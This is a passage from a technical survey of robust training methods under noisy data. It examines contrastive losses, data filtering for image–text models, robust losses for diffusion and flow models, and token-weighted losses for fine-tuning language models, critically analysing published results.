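Their theory also leads to a recommended λ of 1/(K + 1) for RINCE, which agrees with the calculation above. The supporting experiment is less convincing. Among four values of λ between 0.08 and 0.11, 0.09 did best. This matches the formula for ten negatives, but a batch of 512 images supplies hundreds of negatives.

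When labels are very unreliable, a simpler option is to ignore them. In one comparison, supervised contrastive learning beat the self-supervised method SimCLR at low noise rates, but its performance fell steeply as the noise increased. SimCLR does not use labels during pretraining, so label noise cannot affect that stage.

### A β-divergence for pairs

The β-divergence can also limit the pull of a badly matched pair. Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2023), in *Variational Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Using Beta Divergence*, train a network that turns each image into a normal distribution over features and draws a sample from it. They then replace the usual similarity inside InfoNCE with one that depends on the distance d between two samples as

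((1 + β)/β) · exp(−βd/2σ²).

(The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would push true pairs apart.) This similarity flattens as d grows, so very distant features hardly attract each other. With the paper's settings, β = 0.005 and σ = 0.5, the slope is proportional to exp(−0.01d) and falls to half its initial value at a distance of about 69. Whether this flattening protects against false pairs depends on how far apart the features typically are.

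They tested the method on face attributes such as hair colour. After training on the curated CelebA dataset, a linear classifier scored 89.23% with the β-divergence and 89.20% without it. They also pretrained on 392,220 web images, many of which were not faces, and then fine-tuned on a tenth of CelebA's labels. The β-divergence raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.0% in this second test, and SimCLR scored 89.9%.

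The almost unchanged results on clean data and the gain on noisy data are consistent with a robust method. But each positive pair was two versions of the same image, so the noise was mostly irrelevant images, not false pairs.

### Bad negatives and the temperature

RINCE and SymNCE mainly address false positives. For negatives, *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a useful reading of InfoNCE. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over all distributions close to the observed one. The negative part of InfoNCE has exactly this form:

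τ · log(average of exp(c/τ)) = maximum over Q of [average of c under Q − τ · KL(Q ‖ Q₀)].

Here c is the cosine with a negative, Q₀ is the distribution that supplies the negatives, and Q is any reweighting of it. The worst-case Q weights each negative in proportion to exp(c/τ). The temperature τ sets how strongly moving away from Q₀ is penalized. For a given spread of cosines, the allowed KL distance from Q₀ is roughly proportional to 1/τ², so lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 increases it about 25-fold.

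"Robust" means something different here than in robust statistics. The objective guards against a shift in the distribution of negatives by emphasising the ones that raise the loss most, so a bad sample among them gains weight. In the earlier example, the negative at a cosine of 0.8 took 92% of the negatives' gradient at τ = 0.1, but it would take only 2% at τ = 0.5.

A high temperature is not always safer, so the temperature has to be chosen by experiment. Many bad negatives are false negatives, randomly chosen partners that actually match the sample, as when both are photographs of dogs. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the best temperature fell as the share of false negatives rose. On STL-10, another image dataset, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.2 raised accuracy from 81.1% to 87.9%, about as high as methods designed to correct for false negatives. The paper's explanation is that false negatives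 move the observed distribution further from the ideal one, which has none, so the objective has to cover a wider range of distributions.

The paper's remedy, ADNCE, multiplies each negative's weight by a bell curve centred on a chosen similarity μ. With the default width of 1, the curve is too flat to stop an outlier from dominating at a low temperature. For μ = 0, it would reduce the share of the negative with similarity 0.8 only from 92% to about 90%.

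### Noisy image–text pairs: filtering or a new loss

False pairs matter most in models such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), CLIP's creators collected about 400 million pairs from the web, and the public LAION-5B dataset has 5.85 billion. Builders of such datasets normally filter the raw pairs before training, often using an existing CLIP model to discard pairs whose image and caption have low similarity.

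*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) explains why filtering helps in a simplified setting with linear encoders and a linear loss. A fraction p of the n pairs match, and the rest are random. Without filtering, the error in the features is proportional to 1/(p√n). With a perfect filter, it would be proportional to 1/√(pn), the same as training on the clean pairs alone. If a quarter of the pairs match, reaching the same error as a fully clean dataset takes 16 times as many pairs without a filter and 4 times as many with a perfect one.

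A real filter has to be learned from the same noisy data. In the paper's version, a teacher network trains on half of the pairs and scores the other half, and a student trains on the pairs that score above a threshold. With the best threshold, this method matches the perfect filter's rate when p is large. When p is small, the error no longer depends on p, because some random pairs happen to match well and the filter keeps them. The result requires n to be large compared with 1/p², since otherwise the teacher learns too little to be useful.

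In practice, the gains from filtering can be large. Pareek and colleagues cite work on the DataComp benchmark in which training on a selected 30% of the data gave a better model than training on all of it. But their theory compares filtering only with no filtering, and they leave open whether a single training run could do as well as filtering.

Han and colleagues instead repair a model after training. In every batch, they assume that the pairs CLIP matches least confidently are false. They fine-tune the network to move the image in each of these pairs towards a learned "opposite" of its caption, and use softer targets for the other pairs to allow for false negatives. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model picks the class whose name best fits the image.

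| Training data | CLIP | SoftCLIP | CLIP after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 16.0% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| CC12M | 40.6% | 42.1% | 43.4% |

SoftCLIP changes the training targets from the start, so this is a partial comparison between changing the objective and correcting the model later. On CC3M, handling only false positives gave 19.2% and handling only false negatives gave 17.7%, which suggests false positives do more harm. Linear classifiers on the image features gained less, at most 2 points on each of four datasets. The false pairs may have damaged image-text alignment more than they damaged the image features. Unlearning also adds ten epochs of training, which could account for some of the gain.

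False negatives are common in captioned data as well. *Ambiguity-Aware and High-Order Relation Learning for Multi-Grained Image-Text Matching* (2025) reports that a re-annotation of MS-COCO raised the average number of matching captions per image from 5 to 17.9. Filtering out mismatched pairs does not correct these false negatives.

None of these studies compares InfoNCE trained on filtered pairs with RINCE or SymNCE trained on the unfiltered ones, so they don't directly show which approach is better. For web-scale captions, filtering is the better first step because it has the stronger record at that scale and avoids computation on false pairs that a robust loss would still process. A robust loss is more attractive when the dataset is too small to discard much of it, or when no good teacher exists, as with an unusual kind of sensor. Both approaches score a pair by how well some network already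 matches it, so both can reject valid pairs that are difficult. With a filter, though, someone can inspect the rejected pairs before training.

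## Robust training of diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Its standard training loss is squared error. The mean minimizes squared error and is sensitive to outliers, so we might expect the diffusion model to be sensitive to them too. Several groups have tried to replace squared error with a loss that grows more slowly or levels off as the error increases.

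### Predicting the added noise

For each training step, the program takes an image x₀, picks a noise level t at random and computes

x_t = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · η.

Here η is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every pixel value, and aₜ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. The network receives x_t and t and outputs η̂, a prediction of η. The loss is the squared length of the residual, ‖η − η̂‖².

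This loss comes from an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of an image. The model treats each denoising step as a Gaussian with a fixed variance and a learned mean. The bound is a sum of KL divergences, one per step, between the correct Gaussian and the model's, plus terms for the endpoints. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Each KL term is therefore a weighted squared error, though most practical systems drop the weights.

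The gradient of the squared error with respect to the prediction is twice the residual. If 20% of the images are corrupted and their residuals are three times as long as the others', they account for 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, of the total gradient magnitude.

Some corrupted images have large residuals because they already contain Gaussian noise, which the network cannot separate from the noise added in training. If the two are equally strong, the network can explain only half of the added noise's variance, even when given the clean image.

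### Divergence-weighted denoising

Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, replace the KL divergence at each step with another divergence. They start from the mismatch m, which is half the squared distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. Means that are two standard deviations apart give m = 2. In terms of the noise prediction,

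m = wₜ · ‖η − η̂‖²,

where wₜ depends only on the noise schedule.

At a random point drawn from the model's Gaussian p, the likelihood ratio is r = q/p, where q is the correct Gaussian. Log r is normally distributed with mean −m and variance 2m. Any divergence that averages a function of r under p therefore depends only on m, and the paper writes it as h(m).

- For the KL divergence, h(m) = m, which is the usual weighted squared error.
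- The squared Hellinger distance averages 2(√r − 1)². Since r has mean 1 and √r has mean e^(−m/4), h(m) = 4(1 − e^(−m/4)).
- The negative exponential divergence averages e^(1−r) + r − 2. It has no closed form, but computing it numerically adds less than 1% to the time per training step.

Training on h(m) instead of m multiplies each sample's gradient by the slope of h. The table gives this weight, with the last column computed by numerical integration.

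| Mismatch m | KL | Hellinger, e^(−m/4) | Negative exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

For large m, both robust weights fall at the same exponential rate, but the negative exponential weight has an extra factor of about 0.68/√m. It also falls faster for small m, roughly as 1 − m, compared with 1 − m/4 for the other.

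A sample's pull is its weight times the length of its residual. Under the Hellinger distance, the pull is largest at m = 2 and then falls towards zero, so the loss is redescending in the residual. A β-divergence with β = 0.25 gives the same weight as the Hellinger distance in a regression with Gaussian errors.

The scale of m matters a lot in practice because the formula sums the error over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. With Li and Dong's noise schedule and a step variance equal to the noise added in that step, wₜ is about 0.0055 halfway through the 1,000 steps, so an untrained network that predicts no noise has m ≈ 17 and a Hellinger weight of 0.015. At the lowest noise level, wₜ is 0.5, and a network that misses only a tenth of the noise variance has m ≈ 154 and a weight of about 10⁻¹⁷, for clean images as well as corrupted ones. Averaging the error over the 3,072 values instead would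 keep the untrained network's weight above 0.88 at every noise level, which gives little robustness. Anyone implementing this loss should therefore plot the weights at several noise levels before training.

The theory only partly supports the method. Li and Dong prove that the divergence between whole denoising paths is an upper bound on the divergence between data and model. But only the KL divergence splits exactly into a sum over steps, and they do not show that the sum of h(m) is a bound for the others. Their approximation result applies when every m shrinks to zero, where the three divergences are nearly identical anyway. They leave the breakdown point as an open question.

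A robust loss can also change the result on clean data. Many combinations of image and noise produce the same x_t, and squared error trains the network to predict the average noise among them, which the sampling procedure needs. Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss* that predicting this average depends on using squared error. Other losses train the network to predict a different centre, such as a median.

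### Results on CIFAR-10

Li and Dong trained a small model for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 images. They corrupted up to 30% of the images with noise patches, blur, salt-and-pepper pixels or changes in contrast. The table gives the FID (lower is better) as a mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Corrupted images | KL | Hellinger | Negative exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
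| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

The negative exponential divergence has the best mean at every nonzero contamination level, but the evidence is weak. At 30% contamination, its mean is 15.5 points better than KL's, with a standard error of about 20 if we treat the runs as independent. The Hellinger distance is only 1.1 points better than KL. On CIFAR-100, a single run at 30% gave 98.0 for KL, 99.4 for Hellinger and 75.3 for the negative exponential divergence.

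The comparison with older robust losses is even weaker because it uses one seed. At 30% corruption, the Huber loss scored 94.0 and a clipped squared error 90.5, while Hellinger scored 56.2 and the negative exponential divergence 55.1. The last two scores are far better than the three-seed means for the same losses. If this seed is one of the three in the table, the other two runs averaged about 110 for Hellinger and 89 for the negative exponential divergence, so the large lead may be mostly luck.

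Li and Dong also did not tune the thresholds of the older losses. They set the Huber threshold to 1, which is one standard deviation of the added noise. Most errors of a trained network are smaller than that, so this Huber loss is almost the same as squared error. The experiments therefore do not show that divergence-based weights beat a well-tuned Huber loss, and they only tentatively support the claim that these weights beat squared error.

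### Which corruptions a robust loss can handle

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. It draws a straight line from a noise sample at t = 0 to an image at t = 1, and trains a network to predict the line's direction given a point on it. Heilmann and Ochs (2026), in *Euclidean Distance-based Flow Matching*, replaced the squared length of the prediction error with the length itself. The gradient with respect to the prediction then has the same size for every sample, however large the error, and the ideal prediction becomes a geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the possible answers.

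They used a much better trained model than Li and Dong did, ran three seeds, and tested one type of corruption at a time. The table shows the FID with 15% of the images corrupted.

| Corruption | Squared length | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Whole image replaced by noise | 29.7 | 19.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper pixels | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Inverted colours | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Patch of noise | 5.5 | 4.7 |
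| Gaussian blur | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Motion blur | 8.5 | 10.4 |

No standard deviation exceeds 0.9, so these differences are more reliable than Li and Dong's. The change does not worsen results on clean data and improves them for most corruptions, but it worsens them for blur. Heilmann and Ochs suggest that blurred images are too close to ordinary ones for a median to reject them. Another possible reason is that a blurred image has little fine detail for the network to confuse with noise. Its residual may then be shorter than an ordinary image's, and a loss that gives more weight to short residuals would give more weight to blurred images. Li and Dong's mixture included blur, which may have hidden some of the benefit for other corruptions.

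Heilmann and Ochs also explain that the effect of outliers at a given point depends on the share of lines through it that lead to an outlier, rather than on the overall contamination rate ε, because the network learns from all the lines through that point. Suppose that 80% of the data lie at 0 and 20% at 10. At t = 0.1, about 32% of the lines through the point 1 lead to the outliers. The average endpoint is 3.2, but the median is 0, so the median moves samples towards the clean data. At t = 0.5, practically every line through the point 5 leads to the outliers, so even the median moves samples towards them.

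A robust loss can therefore have most of its effect early in generation, when the noise level is high. Heilmann and Ochs prove that when the clean data lie in a bounded region and the outliers lie at one sufficiently distant point, the ideal fit generates a distribution closer to the clean data than the contaminated data are.

Khrapov and colleagues use a smooth version of the Huber loss and vary its threshold with the noise level. The threshold is small at high noise levels and larger at low ones, where the model fills in fine detail. They fine-tuned an image generator on seven subjects or styles, with 45% off-topic images in each training set. The scheduled loss preserved similarity to the clean images better than squared error in five of the seven cases. In the other two, squared error had lost almost no similarity, and the scheduled loss did worse.

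Much larger gains come from judging each image over many training steps. Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour (2026), in *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise*, keep a running average of each training image's squared residual. After a quarter of training, they sharply reduce the weight of images whose average is above the 70th percentile. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they added strong Gaussian noise to 20% of the images.

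| Training method | FID |
|---|---|
| Squared error, clean data | 2.7 |
| Squared error | 73.2 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 67.0 |
| Absolute error | 24.6 |
| Older outlier model (DeepGUM) with running averages | 4.4 |
| Their weights | 2.9 |

The Huber result supports the suspicion that a threshold of 1 is too high. The older outlier model also does well, so most of the gain probably comes from the running averages. A single residual depends heavily on the randomly drawn noise and noise level, and averaging removes much of that variation.

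The noise in this test was four times as strong as the Gaussian noise that Heilmann and Ochs added, so the corrupted images were easier to spot. The 70th-percentile rule also reduces the weight of 30% of the images when only 20% are corrupted, so at least one clean image in eight loses half its weight or more. Kurucu and colleagues warn that these clean images may include rare valid examples, and that corrupted images with small residuals keep their weight.

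If some images are known to be clean and others are known to be degraded, a diffusion model can still learn from the degraded ones. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) proposes training on them at particular noise levels.

### Huber and trimmed losses for finding defects

Anomaly segmentation means marking the defective pixels in an image. A diffusion model trained on normal images can do this by adding noise to a new image, removing the noise and comparing the result with the original. The model should redraw a scratch as normal surface, so the scratch shows up as a difference. If the training data contain scratches, the model may reproduce the scratch instead.

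*RDDPM* (Moradi and Paynabar, 2025) treats noise prediction as a nonlinear regression and proposes two robust losses for it, the Huber loss and least trimmed squares. The latter drops the samples with the largest residuals in each batch, but residuals also depend on the noise level. Faint noise is hard to distinguish from detail in the data, so trimming a batch with mixed noise levels will tend to drop samples with little added noise, whether or not they are corrupted. Comparing residuals only among samples with similar noise levels would avoid this.

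Their reported results use the Huber loss with a threshold of 0.2. On MVTec, a set of product and texture photographs, they included defective images in the training data. Replacing squared error with the Huber loss raised the area under the ROC curve for defective pixels from 0.76 to 0.78 for familiar kinds of defect, and from 0.69 to 0.71 for unfamiliar kinds.

They also compared their method with two other diffusion detectors on two textures, with synthetic distortions in 20% of the training patches. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

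| Method | Carpet, ROC area | Carpet, AUPRC | Grid, ROC area | Grid, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDDPM | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| DiffusionAD | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| AnoDDPM | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

These leads are weak evidence of robustness, because the other two detectors differ from RDDPM in more than their loss, and RDDPM was also ahead without any contamination. On carpet, all three score close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. The gain of 0.02 over squared error is a better estimate of what the Huber loss contributes.

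A threshold of 0.2 means a fifth of a noise standard deviation, because the loss compares noise with predicted noise. Moradi and Paynabar instead describe it as a tenth of the range of pixel values. Detection was worst at a threshold of 0, which they interpret as absolute error. But their formula gives a loss of zero for every residual at that setting, so the network may not have learned anything.

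### Robust score matching

Noise prediction is a form of score matching, where "score" means the gradient of the log-density with respect to the data, not the parameters. Schwank and colleagues provide guarantees for a robust version, but only for exponential families, a class of much simpler models. For these, the score matching loss is a quadratic function of the parameters,

½ θᵀΓθ − gᵀθ,

where the matrix Γ and the vector g are averages over the samples.

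The method splits the samples into K blocks, averages within each block, and replaces the overall averages with the geometric median of the block averages. This preserves the loss's single minimum, which an ordinary entry-by-entry median could remove. The recommended number of blocks is K = 4εn, where n is the number of samples and ε is the fraction contaminated. With 1,000 samples and 5% contamination, that gives 200 blocks of five, and the 50 bad samples can spoil at most a quarter of the blocks.

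The estimate converges to the true parameters even if the bad samples take arbitrary values, as long as the number of bad samples grows more slowly than n. The contaminated fraction must therefore shrink to zero, so the theorem does not guarantee full recovery when a constant 5% of the data are bad.

A test on monthly rainfall at 30 weather stations used the model to find which stations depend on one another. Links across the Alps counted as errors, because high mountains block clouds. With 5% of the records corrupted, 7.0% of the links found by the method crossed the Alps, compared with 13.5% for ordinary score matching. With 20% corrupted, the figures were 10.5% and 22.4%. A deep network's loss is not quadratic in its parameters, so neither the method nor its guarantees carry over directly to diffusion models.

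### Diffusion features under contamination

These studies evaluate only generated samples, detected defects or recovered links. The inner layers of a diffusion network can also serve as a representation, but no published study appears to train a diffusion model on contaminated data and then test its frozen features.

The closest work studies corruption outside the diffusion model's training data. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) changes up to 80% of the labels used to fit a linear classifier on diffusion features. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that diffusion features are more robust to deliberately perturbed test images than a standard classifier's features are.

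A better FID does not show that robust training has improved a diffusion model's features. FID evaluates only the generated images, so a model that reproduces corrupted training images gets a poor score whether or not its features for clean images are damaged. A robust loss could even make the features worse if it suppresses images with unusual detail.

To find out, one could train models with squared error and with a robust loss on the same contaminated images, freeze them, and fit linear classifiers with clean labels. The test should cover several noise levels. According to *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026), accuracy normally peaks at an intermediate level, but after a model has memorised a small training set, it falls steadily as the noise increases. Someone who tested only one level could therefore mistake memorisation for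 damage from outliers.

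## Fine-tuning language models when some target tokens are unreliable

Supervised fine-tuning continues training a pretrained language model on a smaller set of prompts with example responses. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the next token (a word or part of a word) in the recorded response. Some of these tokens are unreliable even when most of the response is good, as when an otherwise correct proof contains an arithmetic slip. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) applies the contamination model to single tokens, so that a fraction ε of the pairs of context and next token come from a noise distribution.

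Unlike the GPT-2 models trained from scratch on corrupted text, a pretrained model already has good estimates of what usually comes next. A very low p may therefore indicate a bad token, and several recent losses give such tokens less weight.

### The gradients of −log p and −p

The simplest alternative to −log p is the plain-probability loss, −p. Let z be the logit of the recorded token. For a softmax, the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

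- for −log p: −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)
- for −p: −p(1 − p)

The two gradients differ by a factor of p. The table gives their sizes, along with those of two other losses discussed below.

| Probability p of the recorded token | −log p | −p | −p¹⁰, divided by 10 | −log p, only if p ≥ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.1 |
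| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The likelihood loss, −log p, gives the largest gradients to target tokens with a low model probability p, while −p gives the largest gradients to tokens with p near 0.5. If a response has 95 tokens at p = 0.9 and five at p = 0.01, the five unlikely tokens account for 34% of the gradient under −log p and 0.6% under −p.

The same factor makes a model trained with −p slow to learn anything new. In a model with only two possible tokens, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as long under −p as under −log p. Raising p from 0.00001 to 0.5 takes about 8,000 times as long.

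Both losses belong to the family (1 − p^α)/α, whose gradient has size p^α(1 − p). The loss approaches −log p as α goes to 0 and equals 1 − p at α = 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* that for α between 0 and 1 this is generalised cross-entropy, an existing loss for training with wrong labels.

The weight p^α is also the one that the β-divergence uses, but this family leaves out the correction term, which changes the best fit. If a sentence continues with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the best fit under −log p gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Under −p, the best fit gives the first word a probability of 1. (Wang, Liu and colleagues state a theorem in which the true probabilities minimise the expected loss for every α. At α = 1 this is wrong, because in this example the true probabilities have an expected loss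 of 0.42 and certainty has one of 0.30.)

In return, −p is a symmetric loss, because its values for all possible target tokens add up to the same number whatever the model predicts. Uniformly random wrong tokens therefore do not move its minimum.

### Results in familiar and unfamiliar domains

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared these losses on 8 model backbones and 27 benchmarks. They used the average p of the training tokens before fine-tuning as a rough measure of how well the model already knew the domain. Mathematics was the familiar domain, medicine was intermediate, and the unfamiliar domain was a set of puzzles they generated, in which the model has to read text drawn with keyboard characters. The scores are average accuracies, or exact matches for the puzzles.

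| Training data | Model | Average p before training | −log p | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Character puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, dropping tokens with p below 0.2 did about as well as the −p loss, and slightly better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 38.2%. Accuracy on mathematics levelled off at about α = 1 and stayed flat up to α = 10. On the puzzles, the smallest value tested, α = 0.1, was the best.

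Results in other domains fit the pattern. For a model specialised in code, −p raised the average score on programming tests from 74.7% to 77.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B, likelihood scored 16.2% and −p scored 13.3% in seven languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Nepali. In general instruction-following, the share of comparisons won by the model trained with −p rose with model size, from 41% at 3 billion parameters to 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion.

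Li and colleagues also varied which tokens they trained on. In mathematics, the least likely 10% of tokens accounted for most of the shortfall of likelihood training, and training only on the most likely 10% worked best. They conclude that unlikely tokens act mainly as noise for a strong model. But the experiment shows only that learning these tokens lowered the score, and a valid but unusual way of writing a solution could lower it just as an error could.

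### Why the better loss might depend on the model

Their theoretical argument compares how fast each loss, at the start of training, raises the probability of the true token, which may differ from the recorded one. The model gives every token the same probability at the weak end, while at the strong end the true and recorded tokens together usually have most of the probability. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that likelihood raises the true token's probability faster at the weak end and −p does so at the strong end.

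We can see why by taking one small step on the logits, as their simplified setting allows. Suppose the model gives probability 0.01 to the recorded token and 0.9 to another token, with the remaining 0.09 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary.

| Which token is right | Change in the right token's probability, −log p | Same, −p |
|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite | −0.090 | −0.0009 |
| The recorded token | +0.018 | +0.00018 |

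The changes are per unit of step size. Likelihood does 100 times as much harm as −p if the recorded token is wrong, and 100 times as much good if it is right. We cannot tell from p which case applies. In this setting, a model trained with −p never learns a correct token faster than one trained with likelihood, so −p can do better only by reducing the damage from wrong tokens. It can therefore outperform likelihood for strong models only if some targets are unreliable and the model knows the domain.

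A test on multiple-choice science questions supports this reading. With the original labels, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 95.0% when fine-tuned with likelihood and 93.4% with −p. After Li and colleagues added wrong labels, the scores were 27.0% and 91.6%. They classify the clean version as the weak end and the noisy version as the strong end, although the model scored 82% on the same test questions before fine-tuning and only the quality of the labels differed between the versions.

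However, the size of the collapse is puzzling. They say only that the amount of noise was small, and mild random errors should leave the right answer the most probable. A score of 27% is close to what guessing among four options would give, so something else may have gone wrong in the likelihood run.

### Using more than the token's own probability

Later methods try to separate errors from gaps in knowledge by bringing in more information.

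DEFT, a method by Wang, Liu and colleagues, sets α separately for each recorded token, as the sum of the squared probabilities the model gives to all possible tokens. This sum is near 1 when the model is confident and near 0 when it spreads probability over many tokens. If a recorded token has p = 0.01 and the model gives 0.95 to another token, α is about 0.9 and the recorded token's weight is 0.016. If the model instead gives 0.01 to each of 100 tokens, α is 0.01 and the weight is 0.95.

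A model trained with DEFT therefore still learns from unlikely tokens when its predictions are uncertain. In mathematics, DEFT did about as well as −p, scoring 36.6% against 35.8% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a mixture of general and mathematical data, it averaged 24.0%, against 23.2% for −p and 22.3% for likelihood. But when the model is confident and wrong, DEFT gives little weight to the tokens that would correct it.

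Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, ask which distribution a loss pulls the model towards. They write this target as

γ · (recorded token) + (1 − γ) · (distribution over alternatives).

Likelihood has γ = 1, so its target probability for the recorded token is 1. The −p loss has γ = p and takes its alternatives from the model's current predictions. If the model gives the recorded token a probability of 0.01, the target is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02. The −p loss therefore changes the prediction for such a token very little, whether the token is an error or something the model has yet to learn.

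Their remedy keeps γ = p but draws the alternatives partly from a teacher, usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This method had the best average in all ten combinations of data and model, but the teacher supplies information that the other losses lack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the OpenR1 mathematics data, likelihood scored 40.6%, ordinary imitation of the teacher 47.4% and the new method 49.5%, so most of the gain there came from having a teacher.

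A third approach computes the token weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that weights computed from the model being trained reinforce themselves. Tokens that start out likely receive large weights and approach certainty, while unlikely ones receive small weights and their probabilities fall towards zero. A frozen copy avoids this loop. It also keeps a bad token's weight low after the model being trained has begun to memorise that token, when a weight based on the current model's probabilities would rise. The copy has to be the original model, because fine-tuning it on as few as 2,000 examples made the token weights much less useful.

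A frozen model's gaps in knowledge remain throughout fine-tuning, so its probabilities can be a poor guide to which tokens are unreliable. In a medical test with LLaMA-2-7B, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues used the pretrained model's probabilities to select half of the tokens for training. Training on the most likely half gave 30.6% accuracy, below the 31.4% of the model before fine-tuning, and training on the least likely half gave 35.7%. Training on all tokens with ordinary likelihood gave 33.4%. The unlikely tokens were the useful ones here, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found in mathematics.

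### Where the studies agree and conflict

The advantage of −p over likelihood on short mathematical solutions is well replicated. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on the NuminaMath collection, three groups report scores of 16.7% to 17.0% with likelihood and 32.1% to 32.9% with −p.

The advantage disappears with longer solutions. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematical reasoning of three average lengths. The scores are average accuracies in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks.

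| Model | 426 tokens: −log p | −p | 1,337 tokens: −log p | −p | 9,062 tokens: −log p | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

All three datasets are mathematical, so familiarity with the domain cannot explain the reversal. Yu and colleagues suggest that unlikely tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, while in long ones many mark a change of direction, such as "wait" or "alternatively". A model that under-learns these tokens loses track of its reasoning. After training with −p on the longest solutions, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer, compared with 14,000 under likelihood, which suggests that it had not learned when to stop. But both Qwen3 models wrote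 shorter answers under −p than under likelihood and still scored worse. The datasets also differ in source, since the short solutions come from NuminaMath and the others from a language model.

The results of Xie and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the pattern of −p suiting stronger models. On OpenR1, −p scored 39.0% against 19.7% for likelihood with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but 32.2% against 40.6% with the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On medical data with LLaMA-3.1-8B, −p lost by 9 points, whereas Li and colleagues found a gap of about 1 point.

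Differences between runs may account for part of this. Li and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the character puzzles after likelihood training, while Wang, Liu and colleagues report only 0.8%. DEFT's 43.0% is 7.8 percentage points above the first figure and 42.2 above the second. The average p before training is therefore a useful first indication of which loss to try, but cannot replace a comparison on held-out data.

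### Wrong answers and wrong tokens

None of these comparisons directly measures how many target tokens are bad. Yu and colleagues came closest by sampling 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems and training separately on the 22,222 with correct final answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones.

Training only on solutions with wrong answers did surprisingly little harm. Averaged over four models, accuracy on mathematics fell from 34.4% to 33.5% with the likelihood objective and from 36.0% to 35.2% with −p, so −p gave practically no extra protection.

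But most tokens in a wrong solution can be correct. One wrong token in a solution of 1,337 is a contamination rate of less than 0.1%, though the mistake may also spoil a few later steps. Yu and colleagues note that many of their wrong solutions were nearly correct, with sound reasoning until a late mistake. An error also may not have a low p. After a wrong intermediate result, the tokens that follow from it can be highly predictable, and −p gives them nearly the same weight as likelihood does.

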